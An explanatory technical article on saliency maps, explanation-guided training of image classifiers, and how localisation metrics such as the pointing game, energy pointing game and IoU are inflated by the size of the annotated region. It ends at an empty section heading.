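# Localisation metrics, region size and the evaluation of explanation-guided image classifiers

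## Saliency maps, annotated regions and training on explanations

An image classifier, usually a neural network, takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "bicycle" or "waterbird". Its developers train it on labelled pictures, adjusting the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from the labels. The labels give the class of the object in a picture but not its location. Explanation-guided training, which some papers call model guidance, adds the location. People mark the pixels that belong to the object, a procedure computes a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to the classifier's score, and a second term in the loss penalises the network when the heatmap highlights pixels outside the marked region. Researchers usually report the success of this training with a localisation metric, a score for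 how well the heatmap agrees with the region.

Researchers do this work because a classifier can reach the right label by using cues it was not meant to use. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied this problem with Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds of either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, had water behind them, and 95% of the landbirds had land. A ResNet-50, a standard network for images, labelled the training pictures perfectly. Its accuracy on test pictures was 97.3% when the four combinations of bird and background were weighted as in training, but only 60.0% on the worst combination. The network had used the background as a shortcut, a cue that predicts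 the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task.

A saliency map is a heatmap that gives each pixel a number for how much it contributed to the classifier's score for a class; many papers call it an attribution map. It can expose a shortcut from a single picture, whereas test accuracy exposes one only if somebody has collected pictures that break the correlation. If the high values for "waterbird" lie on the waves, the classifier is probably recognising the bird by the water. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) shows the reverse case, in which an ordinary network labels a waterbird on land as a landbird and the map highlights the scenery.

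### Four kinds of saliency map

There is no reference value for how much each pixel contributes to a classifier's score. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, but the classifier returns only one score per class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that infinitely many ways of dividing a score among the pixels are therefore consistent with it. Each attribution method uses its own rule to divide the score, and Rao and colleagues worked with four of these methods.

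*Input times gradient* extends to networks a method that works for linear models. A linear model's score is a sum of pixel values times coefficients, and each product is that pixel's contribution. In a network, the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as a pixel changes, replaces the coefficient. This method can miss a pixel's contribution when the score levels off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one input that rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the method gives no credit to the function's only input.

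*Integrated Gradients*, the remedy Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference picture $x'$, usually a black one, to the actual picture $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is one half, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a contribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score. In general, the values of the map sum to the difference between the scores for the picture and the reference. Each map takes 20 to 300 gradient computations. Rao and colleagues avoided this by using a modified type of network for which a single backward pass gives the exact result.

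*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method of the same name that works on a late layer of the network, where the picture is represented by a coarse grid of cells, each with values on many channels. The method averages the gradient of the class score over each channel to get a weight for that channel, forms the weighted sum of the channels, sets negative results to zero and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. The grid is 14 by 14 in the VGG networks of the original paper. It is 7 by 7 in the ResNet-50 that Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used to produce such maps in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, so each cell covers a block of 32 by 32 pixels. A bird 40 pixels across covers little more than one cell, and the enlargement spreads that cell's value over its neighbours.

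*B-cos contribution maps* come from B-cos networks, which are designed to be explainable. For any given picture, the network's whole computation is equivalent to multiplying the picture by one matrix that depends on the picture. The design encourages this matrix to align with the input during training. Multiplying each pixel by its entry in the matrix gives the map. Unlike the other three methods, which can explain an ordinary network after training, this one works only with B-cos networks.

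The choice of layer matters as well as the choice of method. Rao and colleagues computed detailed maps at the input and coarse maps at the last convolutional layer. At the last layer of a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and input times gradient differ only in the removal of negative values, and their results are nearly the same.

It is an open question how far such maps can be trusted. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the field in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and conclude that every method rests on assumptions, such as what counts as the absence of a pixel. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also distinguish attribution from causal effect, which is how the score would change if someone intervened on the pixels. Most maps show causal effects only under conditions that papers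 rarely state.

### Boxes, masks and notation

Annotators can mark an object with a bounding box or a segmentation mask. A bounding box is a rectangle around the object, defined by two opposite corners. A segmentation mask follows the outline pixel by pixel, so the annotator has to trace the whole contour. Rao and colleagues call boxes "much cheaper" than masks but give no figure, and they add that even boxes become expensive when the annotator must be an expert. Boxes are less precise than masks because they always include some background, which may fill most of a box around a heron or a pair of skis. Instead of using annotators, Petryk and colleagues give the phrase "a photo of a bird" to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures, and use its Grad-CAM map for that phrase as a rough marking of the bird.

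For a picture of $H$ by $W$ pixels and one class, the mask $M$ is a grid of zeros and ones, with $M_{hw} = 1$ where pixel $(h,w)$ lies in the annotated region. The region may be a box or an outline. If the picture contains three bicycles, the region for "bicycle" is the union of all three. $A$ is the saliency map and $A^+$ its positive part: the same map with every negative value set to zero, which leaves only the evidence in favour of the class. The area fraction

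$$a = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}$$

is the share of the picture that the region covers. A box of 112 by 112 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224 has $a = 0.25$.

### The joint objective

Explanation-guided training minimises a sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$$

The classification loss compares scores with labels. The explanation loss compares the saliency map with $M$. Some versions penalise only highlights outside the region, while others also penalise a lack of highlights inside it. The guidance weight $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation loss counts. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the baseline model, against which researchers measure any gain.

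The objective in this form goes back to *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017), which labelled its two main terms "right answers" and "right reasons". Drucker and Le Cun had penalised large input gradients in 1992, but across the whole input and without human annotation. From 2007, Zaidan and others had trained text classifiers on passages that annotators had marked as reasons. Ross and colleagues had people mark the irrelevant parts of the input and penalised the squared gradient there. They chose not to reward large gradients on the relevant parts, because a network that makes a confident prediction can properly have small gradients even there, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

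Their clearest demonstration used handwritten digits. They placed a small grey patch in a random corner of each picture, and its shade encoded the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network that had reached 96% accuracy on test digits without patches reached 99.6% in training and 55% in the test with the patches added. When they penalised gradients on the patches, test accuracy returned to the level of the plain digits. This 2017 result comes from a toy problem, with a network of two small hidden layers and a shortcut whose position they knew exactly.

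Developers normally choose settings such as $\lambda$ by accuracy on held-out validation images, but if those images contain the same shortcut, this favours a model that exploits it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda$ until the two loss terms are of similar size, and found that missing this by a factor of ten did little harm. A much larger value overwhelmed the classification loss and left the network's predictions no better than chance. Values of $\lambda$ can't be compared across papers because explanation terms come on very different scales. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, while Rao and colleagues used values between 0.0005 and 0.005 for one of their losses.

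The saliency map must also be differentiable, because training changes each weight according to the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, and the explanation loss depends on the weights only through the map. If the map already contains gradients, they must be differentiated again. This requirement excludes methods such as RISE, which treats the network as a black box and scores many partly hidden copies of the picture. Petryk and colleagues instead used RISE as a check after training. The existing B-cos software left the picture-dependent matrix out of the derivative computation, so Rao and colleagues had to write a new version before they could train on B-cos maps. To reduce computation, they also calculated the explanation loss for only one randomly chosen class per picture at each step.

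Ross and colleagues reason that if "explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior", then constraining the explanations should change the behaviour. The method depends heavily on that condition. The second term in the loss measures where the map is bright, not whether the network uses the background, so gradient descent can lower it even if the network still uses the background. Sarpong and Commey cite several studies in which deliberate manipulation produced arbitrary maps with negligible change in the prediction. Guided training is not a deliberate attack, but those studies show that the map can change while the model's behaviour stays almost the same.

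### Datasets and classification scores

Rao and colleagues tested guidance on two collections of ordinary photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014, and on Waterbirds-100, a stricter version of Waterbirds. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Sauter, Miletić and colleagues, 2024) repeats much of that work and lists the sizes of the datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | Training | Validation | Test |
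|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 20 | 2,501 | 2,510 | 4,952 |
| MS COCO 2014 | 80 | 73,872 | 8,209 | 40,504 |
| Waterbirds-100 | 2 | 4,795 | 1,199 (600 used) | 5,794 |

A photograph in VOC or COCO can show several classes at once, and the classifier has to answer "present" or "absent" for each. Plain accuracy flatters it. On a VOC picture with a single object, answering "absent" twenty times is right nineteen times. The usual score is therefore F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "present" answers that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of objects present that the classifier reports):

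$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A classifier that never answers "present" finds nothing and gets an F1 of zero.

*Mind the GAP* (2024) counts 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land in the original Waterbirds training set. Petryk and colleagues created Waterbirds-100, which has no such exceptions in its training set, so the training labels don't show whether the bird or the background determines the class. In the test set, half of each kind of bird appears on the wrong background, with 2,255 landbirds on water and 642 waterbirds on land. Rao and colleagues also removed the mismatched images from the validation set, leaving 600, because using them to choose a model would have leaked information about the test set. Waterbirds remains a common benchmark; *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on the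 original dataset and on a version with corrected labels.

The most informative measure for these data is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it does worst. A classifier that used only the background would score 100% on the two matching combinations, 0% on the other two and 50% overall. The baseline B-cos network of Rao and colleagues performed between that and a classifier that used only the bird. It correctly classified 99.4% of landbirds on land, 96.5% of waterbirds on water, 43.4% of waterbirds on land and 37.2% of landbirds on water. The paper reports waterbirds on land as the "worst group" throughout, although this network did worse on landbirds on water.

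Waterbirds-100 has a known shortcut and a test set in which relying on it causes errors, but VOC and COCO have neither. Their test photographs resemble the training photographs, so a road behind a car is as useful a clue in one as in the other. Rao and colleagues found that better localisation mostly went with a somewhat lower F1, and Sauter and colleagues doubt that using context in such pictures should count as a fault at all. Sundararajan and colleagues encountered the same difficulty in 2017, when they considered scoring maps by the share of attribution inside a hand-drawn box. Their map for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf, which may well have helped the network identify the insect. They concluded that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a fault in the network from a fault in the map. Guided training makes this distinction harder, because it optimises the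 map directly, often towards the same kind of region that the metric later uses for scoring. A rise in a guided model's localisation score could therefore mean that the classifier makes better use of the object, or only that the map shows it doing so.

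## How the pointing game and related metrics score a saliency map

Five common localisation metrics use different properties of the saliency map, such as the position of its highest-valued pixel or the sum of its values, so the same map can score well on one metric and badly on another.

An invented map of 10 by 10 cells makes the differences easy to compute. The annotated region covers 20 cells, so $a = 0.2$. Eight cells inside the region hold 0.75 each and the other twelve hold zero. Outside, one cell holds 1.0, twelve hold 0.25 each and the remaining 67 hold zero. The values add up to 10, with 6 inside the region.

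### The highest pixel

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced the pointing game to compare ways of drawing maps for a finished classifier. They gave each method a category known to be in the picture, found the highest point of the resulting map, and counted a hit if that point lay on any object of the category. If $p^*$ is the position of the highest pixel, a hit means $M_{p^*} = 1$. For each category $c$ the accuracy is

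$$\mathrm{Acc}_c = \frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c + \text{misses}_c}$$

and the overall score is the mean over categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. The invented map is a miss, because its highest cell lies outside the region.

The pointing game uses only the highest point of a saliency map. Zhang and colleagues saw this as an advantage because very different kinds of maps need little processing before comparison, and a method that marks only a bird's head is not penalised relative to one that marks the whole bird. Pointing game scores mean little without a baseline, though, since pointing at the centre of every picture scored 69.5% on VOC and 27.7% on COCO.

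Scores also depend on how far outside the annotated region a point can fall and still count as a hit. Zhang and colleagues extended the region by 15 pixels on every side, on pictures whose shorter side measured 224, because one of the methods they compared produced maps only 7 pixels across before enlargement. This margin turns a square object 40 pixels wide into a target 70 pixels wide, with about three times the area. It matters much less for an object that fills half the picture. The margin remained in use beyond its original purpose. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) used the implementation in TorchRay, a software library for saliency methods, where 15 pixels is the default.

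Ties can also make the metric lenient. Quantus, a library of explanation metrics, counts a hit if any pixel with the maximum value lies in the region. A detailed map usually has one such pixel. Methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP give a single value to a whole patch of neighbouring pixels, so hundreds or thousands can share the maximum, and only one of them has to lie on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that drawing one of the tied pixels at random removes most of the advantage of these two methods. Averaging every map over blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so that coarse and fine maps are compared at the same resolution, also brought the leading methods' scores closer together.

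Averaging over categories can also distort the score. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022) noticed in *Ablation Path Saliency* that TorchRay enters 0% for any category missing from the sample, which lowers the average. Grad-CAM scored 57.1% on 1,000 COCO pictures but 48.9% on the first 100, and they attribute such drops more to this rule than to harder pictures.

### The share of the positive values

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, extended the game from the highest pixel to the whole map. They multiplied the map by the mask of the bounding box, added up what was left and divided by the sum over the picture. This is the energy pointing game:

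$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{hw}\,A^+_{hw}}{\sum_{h,w} A^+_{hw}}$$

Score-CAM maps have no negative values, so the original definition needed no rule for them. For maps with both signs, *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) states the version above, which drops the negative values. The invented map scores 6/10 = 0.60. The outside cell that determined the pointing game result contributes only a tenth of the total here.

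The first test of EPG used a VGG16 network and 500 ImageNet photographs. Each photograph had one box for the class in question, and the object filled no more than half of the picture. Score-CAM reached 63.7%, Grad-CAM 48.1% and RISE 36.3%, the lowest of eight methods. RISE does far better on the pointing game. In benchmark results that Sagemüller and Verdier quote, it scores 54.7% on COCO against 57.3% for Grad-CAM. The comparison is rough because the pictures differ, but a plausible reason for the gap is that RISE averages many random masks, weighted by the class score, which leaves a positive value on almost every pixel. Its peak can therefore be on the object even when thousands of faint background pixels make up most of the sum.

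EPG does not depend on a map's overall strength (multiplying every value by 100 changes nothing) or on how the values are spread within the region. It is undefined for a map with no positive values, which Grad-CAM sometimes produces. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) found such maps in their tests for *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They had defined the same ratio as EPG but called it relevance mass accuracy.

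Many attribution methods return three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and these must be merged into one before any of these formulas can be applied. Arras and colleagues found no agreed rule for merging them. They tried ten and reported, for each method and metric, the rule that gave the highest score. Zhang and colleagues took the largest absolute value for their gradient maps, so a pixel with −2 in one colour channel came out as bright as a pixel with +2. Keeping only the positive values after this step therefore also keeps evidence against the class.

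### Overlap after a threshold

Intersection over union comes from object detection, where it measures how well a predicted box matches the true one. A saliency map has no edge, so the researcher first has to draw one. They choose a threshold $\tau$, usually a fraction of the map's maximum, and keep the set $B_\tau$ of pixels at or above it. Writing $M$ also for the set of pixels in the region, and bars for the number of pixels in a set, the score is

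$$\mathrm{IoU}_\tau = \frac{|B_\tau \cap M|}{|B_\tau \cup M|}$$

Thresholding the invented map at $\tau = 0.5$ keeps nine cells, eight of them inside the region. The union of these cells and the region contains 21 cells, so IoU is 8/21 ≈ 0.38. IoU falls short of 1 almost entirely because twelve of the region's cells hold zero; the bright cell outside the region adds only one to the denominator.

Lowering the threshold to 0.2 includes the twelve faint cells outside the region. The overlap stays at eight, the union grows to 33, and IoU falls to 8/33 = 0.24. If the same twelve faint values lay on empty cells inside the region instead, IoU would still be 0.38 at a threshold of 0.5, but would rise to 20/21 = 0.95 at 0.2. IoU at a high threshold therefore doesn't show whether a map's weaker values fall on the object or on the background.

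No way of choosing the threshold is neutral. According to *MinMaxCAM* (2021), much of the work on class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, fixed the threshold at 0.2. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) notes that the best threshold varies with the network and the dataset, so a fixed one favours some methods. Using the true boxes to find the best threshold removes that bias but overstates performance, because the boxes would not be available in practice. Zhang and colleagues set their threshold as a multiple of the map's mean and tuned the multiple for each method on held-out pictures, which gave values between 0 and 5.

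Papers also differ in what they compare with the region. Some use the thresholded pixels directly. Others draw the tightest box around those pixels and count a hit if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5, which turns a graded score into a hit or a miss.

Setting the threshold at zero gives a variant that Wang, Fredrikson and Datta call "localization" and credit to an earlier method, Grad-CAM++. Every positive pixel then counts the same, however faint, so the score can miss changes in how strongly pixels are marked. Wang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist small adversarial changes to the picture. For Integrated Gradients, EPG rose from 0.50 on the ordinary network to 0.65 on the resistant one, while IoU at zero went from 0.34 to 0.33. The positive values had become more concentrated in the boxes, but faint positive pixels were presumably still scattered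 over the whole picture.

### Precision and rank

Thresholded precision also discards the faint values, but it measures only how much of the remainder lies inside the region:

$$\mathrm{Prec}_\tau = \frac{\sum_{p \in B_\tau} M_p A_p}{\sum_{p \in B_\tau} A_p}$$

On the invented map, the values of the cells above 0.5 sum to 7, of which 6 lies inside, giving 6/7 = 0.86. Some papers count pixels instead of adding their values, which gives 8/9 = 0.89. Both figures are well above the EPG of 0.60 because the threshold removes the twelve faint cells outside.

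The value-weighted formula gives EPG when the threshold is just above zero, where every positive value counts, and the pointing game when the threshold is the map's maximum, where only the highest pixel remains. The invented map scores 0.60 at the lowest threshold, 0.86 at a middle one and 0 at the maximum, so a researcher free to choose the threshold could report very different scores for the same map.

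An early version comes from Gu and colleagues, who found the original pointing game too forgiving and extended it to all relevant points of the map. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) adopted their version, with a threshold set so that the pixels above it hold a given percentage of the map's total energy. The nine highest cells of the invented map hold 70% of its energy, so a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to 70%. The paper plots the score over a range of percentages, which is more informative than any single setting.

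The fifth metric uses only the order of the pixels. Arras and colleagues set $k$ to the number of pixels in the region, take the $k$ highest pixels of the map and compute the share of them that lies inside:

$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(A) \cap M|}{k}, \qquad k = |M|$$

They called this relevance rank accuracy. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, points out that it is a special case of top-$k$ intersection, in which $k$ can be chosen freely. When $k = 1$, top-$k$ intersection is the pointing game. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) still uses the version with $k$ set to the region's size, applying it to regions marked by experts alongside a second score that covers negative as well as positive evidence.

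The 20 highest cells of the invented map are the bright one outside, the eight inside and eleven of the twelve faint ones, so the top-20 share is 8/20 = 0.40. This is lower than the EPG score because the top-20 share counts these 20 cells equally, whereas EPG gives a cell with 0.25 a third of the weight of a cell with 0.75.

Ignoring the values helps when a map contains an outlier. If the bright outside cell held 100 instead of 1, the top-20 share would stay at 0.40, but EPG would fall to 6/109, or 0.06. IoU at half the maximum would drop to zero, since only the outlier would pass the threshold.

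### Maps that leave most of the region dark

Two more maps on the same grid show the differences between the metrics more clearly. The first has one bright cell, inside the region, and zeros everywhere else. The second has the same positive value in all 20 cells of the region and zeros everywhere else.

| Metric | Invented map | One bright cell inside | Whole region lit evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
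| Pointing game | miss | hit | hit |
| EPG | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision above 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Top-20 share | 0.40 | 0.05 to 1.00, depending on ties | 1.00 |
| IoU at 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The pointing game, EPG and thresholded precision cannot tell the single cell from the full region. All three are forms of precision: they measure how much of what the map highlights is in the right place, and a map can reach the maximum while leaving 19 of the 20 cells dark. IoU also depends on recall, the share of the region that the map covers. If $P$ and $R$ are the precision and recall of the thresholded pixels, counted by number, then

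$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{IoU}} = \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{R} - 1$$

so IoU can never exceed the smaller of the two. The invented map has a precision of 8/9 but a recall of 8/20, and the recall holds its score down. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall over all thresholds for this reason, because the best trade-off between them depends on what the map is for.

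Relevance rank accuracy gives a perfect score only if the region contains exactly the $k$ highest pixels, though their values may be very uneven. Arras and colleagues present it, together with relevance mass accuracy, as a metric that does not require the map to match the object's outline, but for rank accuracy this is true only of the values, not of the ranking. For the map with one bright cell, the other 19 places in the top $k$ go to cells that all hold zero, so the score depends on how the software breaks ties.

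Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of their method and found that the ranking can reverse depending on whether the metric rewards precision or coverage. The contrastive version subtracts the map for "not an elephant" from the map for "elephant", which leaves mainly the animal's most distinctive parts. With GoogleNet on COCO, it scored 53.8% on the pointing game, against 43.6% for the plain version. But when the task was to recover the box around the one dominant object in an ImageNet picture, its error rate was 57.0%, against 38.7% for the plain version. Zhang and colleagues explain that the box task favours maps that cover the whole object.

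Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) report a more extreme case in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*. They trained 100 networks to recognise handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, then combined each picture's 100 maps pixel by pixel. An "intersection" map took the 5th percentile of the values at each pixel, so it was positive only where nearly all the maps were positive. A "union" map took the 95th percentile. The intersection maps scored 0.9999 on relevance mass accuracy and the union maps 0.77. Bykov and colleagues also computed the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen digit pixel has a higher value than a randomly chosen background pixel. On this metric the union maps scored higher, with 0.88 against 0.16 for the intersection maps.

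They attribute the low figure to a lack of coverage, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If the map had left most of the digit at zero, with almost nothing positive on the background, ties would have kept the score at 0.5 or above. For the score to fall to 0.16, most digit pixels must have ranked below the background, so they must have held negative values. Relevance mass accuracy, like EPG, discards negative values, so it scored a map that was negative over most of the digit as nearly perfect.

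A good map need not fill the region. A network may recognise a bird by its beak, and a map that shows only the beak is then correct but gets a low IoU. Arras and colleagues object to IoU for this reason. EPG avoids this problem, but it gives a full score to a map that has shrunk to a few pixels inside the region. With bounding boxes, it also gives full credit for background inside the box. Two variants based on the object's outline, SegEPG and X-SegEPG, are meant to correct this.

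### The assumption that the evidence lies in the region

All five metrics assume that the pixels behind the classifier's decision should lie in the annotated region. Nobody can guarantee this for photographs. Arras and colleagues cite earlier findings that good classifiers failed to recognise a cow on a beach and mistook a lush, hilly landscape without animals for a "herd of sheep". A saliency map that faithfully explained the second decision would highlight the grass.

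The pointing game would count two of Zhang and colleagues' own examples as misses because the maps point away from the named object, though both maps probably do so because of what the network had learned. In a family photograph, the map for the tag "father" concentrated on the child, and they concluded that the classifier strongly associated fathers with the presence of a child. In another picture, the map for a sink pointed at the tap above it because the two so often appear together, and they listed this as a failure.

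Sagemüller and Verdier go further and suggest that the misses may be the most informative cases, since they reveal that a classifier uses an unexpected part of the picture. They still use the pointing game, arguing that existing methods score high, so classifiers must rely largely on the objects themselves, and a useful new method should score about as well. This argument is reasonable for a rough check but weaker for ranking methods, because a high score need not reflect what the classifier uses. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) observes that a method that favours the foreground regardless of what the network does will score higher on all such metrics.

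*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tests the pointing game on a linear classifier of digits, where each pixel's contribution is known exactly and the saliency map is therefore correct. A change too small for people to notice made the top left corner the largest contributor. The classifier's accuracy stayed the same, and its pointing-game score fell from 100% to 0%. The example is artificial, but it shows that the score can change completely without any error in the explanation.

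Arras and colleagues addressed this by building pictures for which the premise holds. They used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple solids on a plain grey surface, and a network that answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The background carries no information, and the question determines which object matters. Objects often stand close together or overlap, which makes it harder for the network to infer a shape from the empty space around it. The collection has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 questions that are more complex.

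Even in this setting, the complex questions leave some doubt about which objects a mask should cover. To count the objects to the left of a grey cube, a network needs the cube and the objects it counts, and perhaps others it has to rule out. Arras and colleagues therefore made three alternative masks for each question, from the strictest to the most inclusive, and a fourth that covers every object in the scene. A method's scores on these scenes are better evidence of its accuracy than scores on photographs, but they come from a network and a task unlike those in guidance studies.

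### Scoring a method and scoring a model

Researchers designed these metrics to compare explanation methods. They drew maps for one trained network with several methods and treated the highest-scoring method as the best. Rao and colleagues instead keep the attribution method fixed, change the network by guided training, and read a higher EPG score as a sign that the network relies more on the object.

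The same formula is used to compare saliency methods and to compare networks, but the two comparisons rest on different assumptions. Comparing methods requires a network that uses the object. If the network relies on the background instead, the method that hides this gets the best score. Comparing networks requires a method that accurately shows what each network uses, and is equally accurate before and after guided training. A single score cannot test either assumption, because it depends on both the network and the method.

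The choice of network and the choice of attribution method affect the score by similar amounts. In Zhang and colleagues' results on COCO, the contrastive method scored 43.0%, 49.6% and 53.8% on three networks, a range of 11 points. On GoogleNet alone, scores ranged from 35.7% to 53.8% across methods. An EPG or pointing-game score is therefore of little use unless the paper names both the network and the attribution method.

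Guided training also breaks a condition that earlier users of the pointing game assumed. As Sagemüller and Verdier state in a footnote, neither the classifier nor the saliency method should have been trained directly on the location annotations. When this holds, agreement between map and region is informative because training did not directly enforce it. Guided training with the Energy loss, which is the negative of the EPG score, optimises the metric itself.

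## Why larger regions give higher scores

A saliency map with no information about the object still scores above zero, because some of its saliency falls inside the annotated region by chance, and more does so when the region is larger. A score of 0.6 can therefore be far above chance on an image with a small region and no better than chance on an image with a large one.

### The chance level

Suppose a map has the same positive value $v$ at every pixel. The picture has $HW$ pixels and the region contains $aHW$ of them, so

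$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{aHW\,v}{HW\,v} = a$$

A uniform map scores 0.05 on a picture where a bird covers 5% of the area and 0.60 on one where a bus covers 60%. These scores are the chance levels for the two pictures.

A map that isn't flat also has an average EPG of $a$ if its values are random and no pixel is more likely than another to be bright. Each pixel then holds $1/HW$ of the total on average, so the region's pixels together hold $a$. In the extreme case of a map with one bright pixel in a random place, the EPG is 1 with probability $a$ and 0 otherwise, which averages to $a$. In the pointing game, a random peak also scores a hit with probability $a$. However, a sparse random map can easily get a perfect score on a single picture, and only the average over many pictures is likely to be close to $a$.

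Thresholded precision and the top-$k$ share have the same chance level, because a fraction $a$ of randomly selected pixels falls inside the region. The chance level of IoU also depends on how many pixels the threshold keeps. If a random selection covers a fraction $b$ of the picture, it overlaps the region on about $ab$ of the picture, and the two together cover $a + b - ab$. If the selection is as large as the region ($b = a$), IoU is $a/(2-a)$.

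| Metric | Chance level | Bird, $a = 0.05$ | Bus, $a = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | $a$ | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| EPG | $a$ | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Thresholded precision | $a$ | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Top-$k$ share, $k$ = size of region | $a$ | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| IoU, selection as large as the region | $a/(2-a)$ | 0.03 | 0.43 |

An EPG of 0.50 on the bus is below chance, because a uniform map would have a larger share of its total there. An EPG of 0.30 on the bird is six times the chance level. Ranking the two maps by EPG alone would therefore wrongly put the bus map first.

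Wang and colleagues noticed part of the problem when they introduced EPG with Score-CAM. The object fills most of the frame in many of ImageNet's validation photographs. They considered these photographs unsuitable for measuring localisation, so they tested only those in which the object's box covered at most half the picture. This keeps each photograph's chance level at or below 0.5, but the level can still take any value below that. If the boxes in their test covered 30% of the picture on average, a uniform map would have scored 30%, only about six points below the 36.3% they found for RISE.

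### Maps that are partly right

Real maps are neither uniform nor perfect. A simple model treats such a map as a mixture: a share $s$ of its energy, meaning the sum of its positive values, lies on the region because of the object, and the rest is spread evenly over the whole picture. The region then also receives its proportional part of the rest:

$$\mathrm{EPG} = s + (1-s)\,a$$

The invented map of the previous section, with an EPG of 0.60 and $a = 0.2$, corresponds to $s = 0.5$.

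| Share $s$ | $a = 0.05$ | $a = 0.2$ | $a = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With $s = 0.3$, the score more than doubles between the smallest region and the largest, although the quality of the map is the same. Large regions also shrink the gains from guided training, because a change of $\Delta s$ in the share changes the score by $(1-a)\,\Delta s$. If training raises $s$ from 0.3 to 0.5, EPG goes up by 0.19 on the smallest region but only by 0.08 on the largest. A researcher who tests on close-ups will therefore report higher scores and smaller improvements than one who tests on distant objects, even if both have trained the same model.

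The inflation can also reverse a comparison between pictures. A map with $s = 0.6$ on the small region scores 0.62, while a map with $s = 0.3$ on the large one scores 0.72.

The effect of region size on the score depends on the quality of the map. Each additional hundredth of area adds $(1-s)$ hundredths to the score, so the effect is strongest for poor maps and disappears for a perfect one. Baseline models usually have poorer maps than guided ones. If this relationship holds, baseline scores should rise more steeply with region size, and the gap between the two should narrow as the regions grow.

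The model's weakest assumption is that stray energy spreads evenly. If $q$ is the fraction of stray energy that falls inside the region, the formula becomes $s + (1-s)q$, with $q = a$ only when the spread is even. Stray energy that clusters just around the object makes $q$ larger than $a$. If the stray energy all falls on a distant shortcut, such as a caption in the corner of the picture, $q$ is zero and enlarging the region doesn't change the score until the region reaches the caption. Most maps probably lie between these cases, with faint values nearly everywhere and a few brighter patches on edges and other objects.

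In *Layer-wise relevance propagation for explaining deep neural network decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell MRI scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people and made heatmaps for the test scans. They then used an anatomical atlas to add up each heatmap's values within each brain area, so the map stayed the same and only the region changed. The sums correlated closely with the size of the areas, both for layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's score among the inputs layer by layer, and for guided backpropagation, which is based on gradients. A large area such as the cerebral white matter could have the highest sum just because it contained many weak values, which Böhle and colleagues note may be statistical noise. They therefore also divided each sum by the area's number of voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of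 pixels. An EPG score is the same kind of sum, taken over one region and divided by the total for the whole picture.

### Subjects in the middle of the picture

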